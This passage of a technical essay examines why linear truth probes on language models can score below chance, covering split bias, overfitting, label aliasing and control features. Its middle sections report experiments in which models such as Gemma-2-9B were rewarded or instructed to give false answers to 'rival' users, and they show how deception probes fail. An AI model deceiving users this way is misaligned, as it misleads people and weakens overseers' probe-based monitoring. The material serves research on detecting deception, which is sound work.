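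They also point out that many more data points per run would remove the bias, but more participants or runs would not. For the city statements, the equivalent is adding more statements per country rather than more countries.

Choosing the order at random in each run removes the bias on average, but scores from single experiments still vary widely. With four runs, three-eighths of the possible sequences give 0 per cent, half give 75 and one-eighth give 100. The mean is 50 per cent, although no single experiment scores 50. Holding out two runs at a time, one with each order, always gives exactly 50 per cent. In the India example, the equivalent is to hold out one true and one false statement together.

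Balancing only the labels is not enough to prevent scores below 50 per cent. In the scanner example, they occur even though every training set has three A's and three B's. Austin and colleagues found that keeping the share of positives the same in every split brought logistic regression back to an AUROC of 0.50 on random data, but the features in that data had no balance built into them. A split of the city statements with equal numbers of true and false statements could still put too many true statements about India in training.

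Removing an unwanted feature from the data can cause the same problem. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) describes classifiers that predict a person's gender from brain scans. Men's brains are larger on average, so the researchers tried to remove brain size as a cue by estimating how each measurement depends on it and subtracting the predicted part. When they did this once for the whole dataset, the classifiers did worse than they should have, and in some realistic simulations they scored significantly below chance. When they estimated the dependence from the training data alone, the bias disappeared.

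Subtraction over the whole dataset leaves no overall relationship, so any relationship that remains in the training part must be reversed in the test part. Marks subtracts separate averages from the plain and the negated statements, which can cause the same reversal. If he computed those averages before splitting the data, any difference left between plain and negated statements in the training part would be reversed in the test part. A probe for `has_not` could then score below 50 per cent even in the trained model. Computing the averages from only the training statements would avoid this.

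In the gender study, discarding examples until the unwanted feature was balanced instead made the classifiers look better than they were, because the people removed tended to be hard to classify.

Görgen and colleagues recommend looking for such faults by running the same analysis on the experimental design itself. In their example, they replace the scanner's measurements with the trial number, 1 or 2, and again get 0 per cent, which shows before anyone has been scanned that the trial order causes the result. The equivalent for a truth probe would be to give every word a fixed random vector, represent each statement by the sum of its words' vectors, and keep the split and the fitting procedure unchanged. An accuracy well below 50 per cent would show that the word counts and the split are enough to cause the problem. Replacing each statement with an unrelated random vector should bring the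 average accuracy back to 50 per cent.

### Sampling with replacement

One commenter proposed drawing about 500 training statements and 100 test statements from each dataset, both with replacement, which means putting each statement back before drawing the next.

This brings average accuracy back to 50 per cent for any rule that relies on words such as "India". Each test statement about India comes from the same ten, five of which are true, whatever the training set contained. A rule that calls them all true or all false will therefore be right about half the time.

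The cost is that some statements appear in both sets. With 500 draws from 1,500 statements, the chance that a given test statement also appeared in training is

1 − (1 − 1/1,500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 28 per cent.

A probe that memorised its training statements would correctly classify the 28 per cent of test statements that also appear in the training set, without detecting truth. If it guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.5, or about 64 per cent. With 1,200 training draws, the overlap would be 55 per cent and the accuracy about 78 per cent.

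The commenter thought some leakage was acceptable, and for a probe with few weights it would be. Leakage is more serious for a probe with 5,120 weights, which can easily memorise 1,000 statements. Discarding the repeated statements from the test set does not help either. The remaining statements are the ones the training draws missed, so they again have too many of the labels that were scarce in training. Holding out whole groups of related statements avoids both problems, but the probe is then tested on words it has not seen.

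### How many labels a probe can memorise

A probe with thousands of weights, fitted to noise, will find some direction that happens to separate the training statements. The objection in the thread rests on such a probe giving one answer to everything, which is true only of the best possible probe.

Thomas Cover proved in 1965 how often this is possible. Take n points in d dimensions and label each one true or false by tossing a coin. If the points are in general position, the chance that a linear classifier with a threshold can separate the two labels perfectly is the chance of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin:

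P = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of n − 1.

With the 5,120 entries of a LLaMA-2-13B activation, the chances for random labels are:

| Training examples | Expected heads | Chance of perfect separation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (80% of the city statements) | 1,199.5 | certain |
| 8,000 (80% of the larger dataset) | 3,999.5 | almost certain |
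| 10,242 | 5,120.5 | 50% |
| 12,000 | 5,999.5 | almost zero |

With 2,400 examples there are fewer than 5,120 tosses, so the number of heads can't exceed the limit and every labelling is separable. With 8,000 examples, the limit is 25 standard deviations above the expected number of heads, so almost every labelling is separable. Perfect training accuracy is therefore uninformative in both experiments.

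Points are in general position when they have no special alignments, such as three on a line or four in a plane. This is probably true of activations of unrelated texts, but the city statements may come close to violating it. If each word added its own vector, the four Baghdad statements would form the flat XOR arrangement that no linear probe can separate. In the shuffled network, small departures from addition may make them separable in principle, but a probe would need very large weights to exploit those departures, and the usual penalty discourages large weights.

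Overfitting alone cannot push a probe's average accuracy below 50 per cent. If each test label were an independent coin toss, any probe, however badly fitted, would be right half the time on average. A probe scores consistently below 50 per cent only if it has learned accidental patterns in the training set and those patterns are reversed in the test set.

A researcher who uses such splits to choose the penalty on large weights might select a probe that overfits more. Austin and colleagues found that the bias favours weaker penalties, because a strongly penalised model's predictions stay closer to the training average.

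### What 10,000 examples change

Marks's check with 10,000 inputs has a larger test set, so its score is more precise. When the true accuracy is 50 per cent, the standard error of the score on n independent test examples is √(0.25 / n).

| Test examples | Standard error | Range that covers 95% of chance results |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.0 points | 46.0–54.0% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 47.8–52.2% |

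A score of 46 or 47 per cent on the city statements could therefore be due to chance, but 35 per cent is too low for that. With 2,000 examples, even 46 per cent would need another explanation.

These figures assume independent test examples and a single fitted probe. Statements about the same city are not independent, so the uncertainty for the city dataset may be larger or smaller. Averaging over several splits does not fix this, because the splits reuse the same statements. Görgen and colleagues cite several studies showing that cross-validated accuracies do not follow the usual coin-tossing distribution, and that tests that assume it give too many significant results, both above and below chance. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues, 2016) reports typical confidence intervals of 10 per cent for cross-validated accuracy in brain imaging.

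The new design probably did more than the precision to remove the low scores. Each input begins with its own random text and has no negated version, so there are no small groups of near-identical inputs with opposite labels. If the last two words were chosen independently for each input, their counts in training would also be no help in predicting the test set. Even if Marks made each label exactly half positive, the correlation between two draws from a pool of 10,000 would be only −1/9,999. But because he changed the size and the design together, we can't tell from the check which change removed the low scores. A larger set of city statements, split in the same way, might still have produced them.

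The check also leaves overfitting in place, since 8,000 training examples are still few enough for a probe to memorise. Overfitting can hide a feature that really is linearly accessible. For the corrected mean-difference probe, assume that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, and let Δ be the distance between their averages in standard deviations. With y for the number of entries divided by the number of training examples, a standard large-sample approximation gives the accuracy as

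Φ( Δ²√(1 − y) / (2√(Δ² + 4y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With Δ = 2, a perfectly fitted probe would be right 84 per cent of the time. With 8,000 examples and 5,120 entries, y is 0.64 and the expected accuracy is only 68 per cent. With 80,000 examples it would be about 83. A penalty on large weights, or a probe that uses fewer directions, can recover some of the loss with the same data.

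Overfitting could therefore partly explain LLaMA-2-13B's poor score on `has_true`. The activation may have contained a usable trace of "true" or "false" that 8,000 examples were too few to isolate. Training the probe on 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples would help to test this. If accuracy were still rising at 8,000, the probe would need more data.

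## When truth coincides with another label in the training data

More training examples help a probe that overfits, but not one trained on data where another label agrees with truth on every example. The fitting procedure receives only activations and a list of labels, so if the lists for truth and the other label are identical, it returns the same weights whichever one the researcher meant. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement perfect aliasing. Testing on a held-out part of the same dataset does not reveal the problem, because the two labels agree there as well.

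How such a probe behaves on other data depends on the activations. Code truth as t = ±1 and the other label as c = ±1, and suppose that the average activation is

x = m + t·u + c·v,

where u is the vector that truth contributes and v is the vector that the other label contributes. As long as c = t, the averages of the true and false examples differ by 2(u + v), and a mean-difference probe takes this as its direction. On data where c = −t, the two averages differ by 2(u − v) instead. The probe then scores true examples higher than false ones by

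2(u + v) · 2(u − v) = 4(|u|² − |v|²).

The sign depends only on which vector is longer. If the truth vector is longer, the probe still works on the new data. If the two are equally long, the probe does no better than chance. If the other label's vector is longer, the probe ranks false examples above true ones. The earlier calculation for XOR directions was a special case, with u and v at right angles.

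More data of the same kind would make the estimate of u + v more precise but could not separate u from v. A few counterexamples may not be enough either. If the labels disagree on a share q of the training examples in each class, the mean-difference direction becomes 2(u + (1 − 2q)v), so if 10 per cent of the examples are counterexamples, the probe still contains 80 per cent of v. Logistic regression can work with fewer counterexamples because its loss is largest on the examples it gets wrong.

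### Association in affirmative statements

Affirmative statements (those without a negation) are the best-known case. In `cities`, truth and association give the same labels, so a probe fitted there may detect either. In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which had been trained only on affirmative statements, and found that it failed on negated ones. They concluded that it had learned something that correlates with truth in its training data but not outside it.

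Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They approximate each activation as the average for its topic plus

τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. They call t_G the general truth direction and t_P the polarity-sensitive one. The product τ·p has a simple meaning in the city statements:

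| Statement | Truth (τ) | Polarity (p) | τ·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Baghdad is in Iraq. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The city of Baghdad is in China. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| The city of Baghdad is not in China. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The city of Baghdad is not in Iraq. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the city and country belong together, so the polarity-sensitive direction is an association direction. The model has the same form as the one above, with t_G as u and t_P as v.

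Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares at layer 12 of the chat version of LLaMA3-8B. They used statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and inventors, together with their negations. When they left one topic out of the fit and tested on it, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC close to 1, whether or not the statements were negated. For t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in five other models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. t_G also worked on German translations and on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data. A classifier built on these directions was 94 per cent accurate on both factual statements and lies that a model told after being given a context for lying.

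The balance between the two directions changes with depth. Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variance along each direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is a rough guide to their squared lengths. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of this variance and t_G for about 0.10. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33, and t_G dominated from the middle layers onwards. The formula predicts that a probe fitted on affirmative statements should classify negated ones the wrong way round in early layers, perform near chance around layer 12, and be accurate in later layers.

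The measurements agree. Probes fitted on `cities` had an AUROC near 0 on `neg_cities` between layers 4 and 10 but generalised well from the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 of a closely related model and found that the direction fitted on affirmative statements did not separate true negated statements from false ones. Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-direction account describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, which can look like a general property when only one layer is studied.

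They also suggest that the early probes capture surface features such as sentence polarity, but the probes seem to capture the association between a city and its location instead. Polarity never varies within `cities`, so a probe can't learn it there, and the wording floor for that dataset is at chance. To separate true from false statements about cities that were not in training, an early probe must use information about where the cities are, and it misses only the effect of "not".

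Marks and Tegmark saw the same change across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in `cities` and `neg_cities`. The two directions are at right angles in later layers and align in still later ones. In the formula, the directions are u + v and u − v, which are at right angles exactly when truth and association contribute vectors of equal length.

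### Published transfer scores and their floors

A probe that transfers from one dataset to another might still rely on wording that the two datasets share. To test this, Garg trains text classifiers on the source dataset and scores them unchanged on the target. Their scores give a wording floor, the level of transfer that wording alone can achieve. The published probe scores are accuracies of Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probes on LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B.

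| Training data | Test data | Wording floor | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `larger_than` and `smaller_than` | `sp_en_trans` | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| `cities` and `neg_cities` | `neg_sp_en_trans` | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| `cities` | `neg_cities` | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| `larger_than` | `smaller_than` | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary cannot come from wording, because the cues in the number datasets don't help classify the Spanish statements. Training on both comparisons also separates truth from "the first number is larger", because the two labels agree in `larger_than` and disagree in `smaller_than`. But in `sp_en_trans`, truth coincides with association between the words and closely tracks the statement's probability, so a probe that detects either one would also do well.

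The transfer from city statements to negated Spanish ones is better evidence for a truth direction. In `neg_sp_en_trans`, a true statement pairs a Spanish word with an English word that is not its translation, so a probe for association would be wrong nearly every time. A probe for probable text would also do badly, because truth and probability correlate at r = −0.89 there. Accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 therefore require a direction that tracks truth across both topics and negation. A model may still produce that direction as a by-product of combining association with "not", as discussed for XORs.

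Training on `cities` alone gives a more mixed result. Garg traces the floor of 0.35 to memorisation, not to wording acting as a strong cue in reverse. The text classifier that Garg's procedure selected, which uses decision trees, memorised which city and country pairs were true. `neg_cities` contains the same pairs with the opposite labels, so the classifier mislabelled every pair it remembered. The linear text classifier memorised less and scored 0.47.

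The 70B probe's score of 0.37 is close to this floor, but probably for a different reason, since a probe for association would also score below chance. By the formula, truth outweighed association in the 13B model, and the reverse held in the 70B model. This may not contradict Marks and Tegmark's view that larger models represent truth more abstractly, because each score comes from a single layer and the balance shifts with depth. The difference between the models may therefore depend on the choice of layers as much as on size. Fitting and testing a probe at every layer of both models would show whether layer choice or size explains it.

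In the number comparisons, the floor is 0.00 because of how the datasets are built. A classifier trained on `larger_than` learns to answer "true" whenever the first number is larger, and that rule is always wrong in `smaller_than`. The 13B probe did almost the same, with an accuracy of 0.07, so its result is no evidence of a truth direction. The 70B probe's 0.55 is much better than the floor but hardly above chance. In Marks and Tegmark's plots, true and false comparisons separate along a common direction in the 70B model but not in the 13B model. A common direction should allow better transfer than 0.55. The probe may have found the right direction but with a threshold that did not carry over, which would lower accuracy without affecting AUROC. Or it may have found a different direction from the one that dominates the plot.

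### The prescribed answer in honest contexts

Researchers who want to detect deception often fit a probe while the model is answering honestly and then apply it where the model may lie. In the honest examples, the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give. If the probe has learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, its accuracy at identifying the truth will fall below chance when the model lies, even if the activations still contain the truth. A reader might take the low score as evidence that the truth is hidden in the activations or missing from them.

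Jayabahu studied this with a game that separates the two labels. The system prompt sets an "access flag" to 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one letter, using a code that the user supplies and that changes from trial to trial. With L for 0 and K for 1, the possible trials are:

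| User | True value | Prescribed answer | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ally | 0 | 0 | L |
| ally | 1 | 1 | K |
| rival | 0 | 1 | K |
| rival | 1 | 0 | L |

Because the code changes, a probe cannot identify the answer from the letter the model is about to produce. With a fixed code, that letter would be another label that coincides with truth in all trials.

If we fit a probe on ally trials and score it on rival trials, its AUROC against the true value and its AUROC against the prescribed answer always add up to 1. In rival trials the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, so switching labels swaps positives and negatives, and every pair that the probe ranked correctly is now ranked wrongly. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth is therefore the same result as an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu confirmed the sum to within rounding error in 751 readings, but this only checks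 the code, because the arithmetic holds for any model.

For the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding truthful answers to allies and false ones to rivals, until it gave a false answer in every rival trial tested. Some other models learned different policies from similar rewards, and others were only instructed to deceive rivals. In each case, Jayabahu fitted one logistic probe on ally trials alone and another on ally and rival trials together, labelling every trial with the true value. The probes read activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer.

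| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC for truth, ally trials only | AUROC for truth, mixed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, original settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
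| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |

*AUROCs are for held-out rival trials at the final layer.*

The true value was still readable in all of these models, including those in which the probe from ally trials was almost perfectly wrong. The mixed probe must use some information beyond the prescribed answer and the user's role, such as a copy of the flag, because truth is the XOR of the two and a weighted sum of them can't compute it. Nor is the mixed probe just the ally-trial probe reversed, since that would misjudge ally trials.

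The reversal also depended on the layer. In the models where the ally probe failed at the final layer, it reached an AUROC of 1.000 at earlier layers. The formula could explain this, since late layers prepare the output and the answer may therefore contribute a longer vector there than the flag does.

Two models, Llama-3.1-8B with the original settings and Mistral-7B, did not show a reversal. They gave every rival the same value regardless of the flag, which made their answers false about half the time, but their ally probes still ranked rival trials by truth. Aliasing therefore does not guarantee that a probe will fail on new data, but we cannot tell from the training data whether it will. We cannot tell from the rate of false answers either, since the instructed Gemma model lied less often than the instructed Qwen model but its probe was just as badly reversed.

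### What the mixed probe's advantage leaves open

The mixed probes had about 700 training examples and the ally probes about 350. Jayabahu did not compare them at equal sizes, so the experiment does not measure how much of the improvement is due to separating the labels. The difference in size probably does not explain the reversal, because a probe with too little data should drift towards an AUROC of 0.5, and 0.006 is far below that. Fitting a probe on 700 ally trials would directly test the claim that more data of the same kind does not help.

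A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the flag's value, so the mixed probe may only be detecting a trace of the "0" or "1" that attention has carried forward. In the rewarded Gemma model, the probe reached 1.000 by layer 4, early enough for copying to be a plausible explanation.

Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit's value, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting a copied digit. The prompt might state that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first holds fewer. Across trials, the larger number appears in either place and the rule uses either "more" or "fewer", so neither the order of the numbers nor the wording of the rule predicts the bit on its own. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. When Jayabahu fitted it on two of the four prompt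 templates and tested it on the other two, it still reached 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

The inferred version reproduced the reversal only weakly. The ally probe fell to 0.374 at layer 40 in a repeat run on Gemma and to 0.285 in Qwen2.5-14B. These models also played unreliably, giving false answers in 54.5 and 63.9 per cent of rival trials, and three attempts to train the full strategy by reward failed. Nobody has yet shown the gap between 0.006 and 1.000 for a fact that the model must work out.

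The model may not use the flag in the form the probe finds, even where the probe can read it. Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the rewarded Gemma model's activations to see whether the model would start telling rivals the truth. In trials where the flag was 1, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

Probes for deception can have a related problem when researchers train them on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The label records which instruction the model received, which may differ from whether it lied. If the model lies at rate h under the honest instruction and rate d under the deceptive one, the two labels agree on

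½[(1 − h) + d]

of the examples, assuming equal numbers of each. With h = 5 per cent and d = 80 per cent, they agree on 87.5 per cent. The better the model obeys, the more completely the labels coincide. In one of Jayabahu's controls, probes could tell the instructions apart even from activations over inserted replies that stated no value at all, so that there was no lie to detect.

Jayabahu cites two 2026 studies in which deception probes scored around 0.37, after reinforcement learning in one and under prompted deception in the other. Aliasing could produce such scores, but Jayabahu did not rerun the experiments and does not claim that aliasing caused the scores.

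### Refitted and frozen probes

A researcher comparing truth probes across prompts or stages of training can refit the probe in each condition, or fit it once and apply the same frozen weights everywhere. Aliasing makes this choice important because many different directions may separate the honest examples perfectly, and a small change in the activations can change which one the fit returns.

Jayabahu compared the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 versions of the system prompt that told the model to deceive rivals. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and it answered with the digit itself instead of a letter. Jayabahu fitted the frozen probe on one prompt and tested it on the other 14. All probes were trained only on ally trials.

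For one prompt, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on rival trials and the frozen probe had 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so a researcher with only the honest data would have had no reason to prefer either one. Across all 14 prompts, AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the refitted probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the frozen probe. Someone who saw only the refitted scores might conclude that certain prompts make the model invert its representation of truth.

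Differences in how often the prompts made the model lie do not explain the spread in scores. With two of the prompts, the model gave rivals false answers about 80 per cent of the time, yet the refitted probe scored 0.998 for one and 0.080 for the other.

A frozen probe can mislead in other cases. When Jayabahu applied a mixed probe from the stated-flag game unchanged to the inferred version, its AUROC on the rewarded Gemma model fell to 0.282. Probes refitted on the inferred version reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the information was present but in a different direction. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores, because a low frozen score can mean that the direction has moved, and a low refitted score can mean that the probe has learned another label.

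### The model's own judgement

Whether the model would call an answer correct is another label that usually agrees with correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates the two using cases in which the model is confidently mistaken about its own answer. Lu had four models of at most 14 billion parameters answer each mathematical problem or question about film actors eight times, and kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. In a separate turn, the model judged one right and one wrong answer to each question. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers.

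| | The model endorses the answer | The model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | labels agree | labels conflict |
| Wrong answer | labels conflict | labels agree |

The activations come from the end of the answer, before the request for a judgement. A probe for correctness should rank correct answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it accepts, while a probe for the model's judgement should do the opposite.

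Lu first fitted an ordinary mean-difference probe on correct and wrong answers from one subject, without using the judgements, and tested it on the conflicting cases from the other subject. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probe ranked the wrong but endorsed answers higher, with an AUROC between 0.567 and 0.874. The aliasing was only partial, because the training data included some conflicting cases. These were not enough to remove the other label from the probe, as in the formula with a small q.

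Next, Lu estimated one direction for correctness and one for self-judgement by averaging over all four groups. The self-judgement direction transferred between the subjects in every model, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction scored below chance in every case, from 0.167 to 0.441. Lu found a similar pattern on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, without fitting anything on either. In the main tests, the difference between the two directions remained after adjusting for answer length and probability.

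The below-chance scores need careful reading. With u for correctness and v for self-judgement, the difference between the two conflicting groups, scored along the correctness direction, is proportional to

|u|² − u · v.

This is negative whenever the two directions overlap strongly enough, even if correctness contributes a substantial vector of its own. Lu's result therefore shows that self-judgement contaminates a plain average for correctness, but not that the activations lack information about correctness. Lu did not test probes that correct for the overlap. The sample consists of questions on which the model gives inconsistent answers and then judges them confidently, so the results do not show how often the two labels conflict in ordinary use.

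The finding also matters for the city statements. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose facts that their models were very likely to have learned, so whether a statement is true and whether the model treats it as true are nearly the same label. A probe trained on such statements may detect what the model treats as true. That would be the right quantity for catching a model that outputs something it treats as false, but not for checking facts, because the probe would label the model's confident errors as true.

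Probes may do better than the model's output where the model is uncertain. Poulis and colleagues cite 2023 work by Kevin Liu and others in which probes that disagreed with the output were often better calibrated, meaning their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right.

### How far one direction reaches

In a recent transfer test, Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sums with a single operation and tested it on statements about cities. Its mean AUROC was 0.96 over three datasets: plain statements, negated ones, and pairs joined by "and". With that mean, its AUROC on negated statements must have been at least 0.88, even if it scored a perfect 1.0 on the other two datasets. A probe for association or probable text would have done badly on negated statements, and sums share almost no wording with statements about cities. The result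 is good evidence that several kinds of correct statement share a direction in the model's activations.

The same direction does not work on harder tasks. Probes trained on sums with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on sums with three. Transfer was also poor on counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, so truth was linearly accessible, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on them. With two cities, the model can check each one directly without keeping a count, so a probe trained on the shorter lists may learn to detect the result of a shortcut that longer lists do not allow. Longer statements also differ in other ways, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length.

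Putting a question about correctness before the statement also changes the truth direction, though different wordings of the question lead to very similar directions. Adding a question can improve transfer too. With a question, the probe trained on one-operation sums reached an average of 1.00 on the three city datasets, and one trained on two-operation sums, which had transferred poorly without a question, reached 0.96.

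Part of this improvement may be aliasing. When a prompt ends by asking whether a statement is correct, the model is about to answer with a word such as "Yes" or "No", and on tasks it can do, that answer matches the truth. A probe could therefore transfer between sums and cities by detecting the coming answer. Assigning random letters to the two answers, as in Jayabahu's game, would separate the answer word from the truth. Adding trials that call for a false answer would also separate the truth from the answer the model is instructed to give.

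*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions given to the same model, and Lu cites it as evidence that instructions can redirect representations of truth. Context can have an effect even without an instruction. According to Poulis and colleagues, Stefan Schouten and others found in 2025 that a premise placed before a statement can change how a probe classifies it.

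There is still little evidence on whether truth directions become more general in larger models. The published transfer scores improve from 13 to 70 billion parameters for number comparisons but get worse for negated statements about cities. Poulis and colleagues tested no models above 9 billion parameters and Lu tested none above 14 billion, so neither can settle the question.

Training on more varied data has a clearer benefit. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and others in which probes trained on one task failed on others, while training on more than 40 datasets improved generalisation. One would expect this if aliasing causes many of the failures. Association coincides with truth in `cities`, and the order of the numbers coincides with truth in `larger_than`, but few other labels will match truth across 40 datasets built in different ways.

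## Features that test linear accessibility better

A truth probe trained on dozens of datasets can still score near chance on a new one. Truth may not be linearly accessible on that dataset, or the probe may have had too little data or read the wrong layer. Researchers can narrow down the cause with a positive control, by running the same procedure on a feature it should find. After his check with 10,000 inputs, Marks wrote that a deeper investigation would need features that are not token-level and are unambiguously linearly accessible, but he did not suggest any.

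### Five requirements

Turned into things that a researcher can measure, the request comes to this:

1. Text classifiers trained on the same examples predict the feature at close to chance.
2. A linear probe is almost perfect on held-out examples with new wording.
3. The same probe fails on a copy of the model with shuffled weights.
4. The model's behaviour, or an intervention on its activations, shows that it has the feature.
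5. The feature is independent of truth, so half the examples that have it are true and half are false.

It is somewhat circular to use a linear probe to confirm that a feature is linearly accessible, then use that feature to test linear probes. This does little harm if the confirming probe has far more data than the procedure under test and can use any layer. Evidence from the model's behaviour also helps, because it doesn't depend on a probe. If the feature's labels are independent of the truth labels, a probe can't predict one by detecting the other.

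Requiring a chance-level wording floor is stricter than necessary. A feature with a higher floor can still be used if that floor is far enough below a perfect score.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who encloses a line of opposing discs flips them to the other colour. Garg used 1,000 games of random legal moves to re-examine the small language model trained on Othello game records. The model's top-ranked next move was legal in 99.94 per cent of positions. Legality depends on who owns which discs, so the model could hardly do this without tracking the board.

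For Othello, the baselines come from summaries of the moves instead of words. The simplest summary contains only the move number and the square. A fuller one adds recent moves, and the fullest also includes who placed a disc on the square and how long ago, so it describes the board as it would look if no disc had ever flipped. Always guessing "empty" scores 0.46.

| Label for each square | Floor: position only | Floor: with recent moves | Floor: with who placed each disc | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
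|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine, theirs or empty | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| black, white or empty | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

Empty squares inflate all these scores, because knowing which squares have been played is enough to identify them. On occupied squares alone, the fullest summary correctly predicts "mine" or "theirs" only 65 per cent of the time. If the linear probe gets every empty square right, its overall score implies about 97 per cent accuracy on occupied squares. The same calculation for black and white gives about 53 per cent, little better than chance.

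That failure has a familiar form. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "theirs" and White is to move, so

black = mine XOR (White to move).

If the model has one direction for "mine" and another for the player to move, but none for their combination, activations for black and white discs have the same average, so a linear probe cannot separate them. A nonlinear probe can combine the two directions, which is why it does better.

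"Mine or theirs" is therefore a good positive control. "Black or white" is an unusual negative control because the information is in the activations, but a sound linear probe must fail to decode it. If a supposedly linear procedure succeeded on "black or white", the researcher should suspect the data. For example, if the dataset contained only positions where Black is to move, "black" and "mine" would be the same label.

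Othello's weakness is that it tests the wrong model. The game model has eight layers and 512 entries per activation, and it has never processed a sentence. Tests on it can reveal faults in the code or the fitting, but they can't show whether the final full stop is a good place to read truth in LLaMA-2-13B. Garg also notes that a summary that guessed flips by rule of thumb would raise the baseline.

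### Candidates in ordinary text

A control feature for truth probes should be read from the same model, layer and position as truth. Association is the closest candidate. In `cities` and `neg_cities` combined, it matches truth on half the statements, so neither predicts the other.

The polarity-sensitive direction that Bürger and colleagues fitted ranks both plain and negated statements by association almost perfectly, which is good evidence that association is linearly accessible. A researcher can check the model's behaviour by having it complete "The city of Baghdad is in". The shuffled network should fail on association for the same reason it failed on truth.

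However, each pair of city and country occurs once with "not" and once without, and the association is the same both times. If one statement is in the training set and the other in the test set, a text classifier could memorize the pair. Holding out whole cities prevents this.

Another feature of this kind is whether a Spanish word and an English word are translations of each other. Its floor is less certain because the dataset is small. Testing it also requires the negated statements, because a plain statement is true exactly when its translation is correct.

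A bit stated in the prompt, such as the flag in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, is easy to read and to vary independently, but a probe may find only the copied digit, which is a token-level feature. The version in which the model has to infer the bit avoids this problem, but the models played it unreliably, so their behaviour is weaker evidence that they had worked out the bit.

Sentiment is independent of factual truth, but individual words such as "superb" and "dull" reveal it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) examined what drives a sentiment probe in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The most informative component appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was about equally active for positive and negative texts, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than the opinion. Another component responded to superlatives, even inside proper names.

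To turn sentiment into a control, a researcher would have to write reviews without obvious sentiment words, such as "I checked my watch after ten minutes" (negative) and "I missed my stop thinking about the ending" (positive). The researcher would then have to confirm that text classifiers are less accurate on these reviews. No published probing test seems to do this. Choosing among ten emotions is a worse candidate for a control, since even the best probe in *From Encoding to Generation* was often wrong.

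The language a text is written in is unsuitable because nearly every word reveals it, so the cues can't be removed without removing the text. Topic is more promising if the training and test sets share no topic words. For example, a probe could be trained to distinguish metals from rivers using copper, zinc, the Rhine and the Nile, then tested on tin and the Danube. A text classifier trained on the same examples would have few useful cues, but all these words appeared in the language model's training data.

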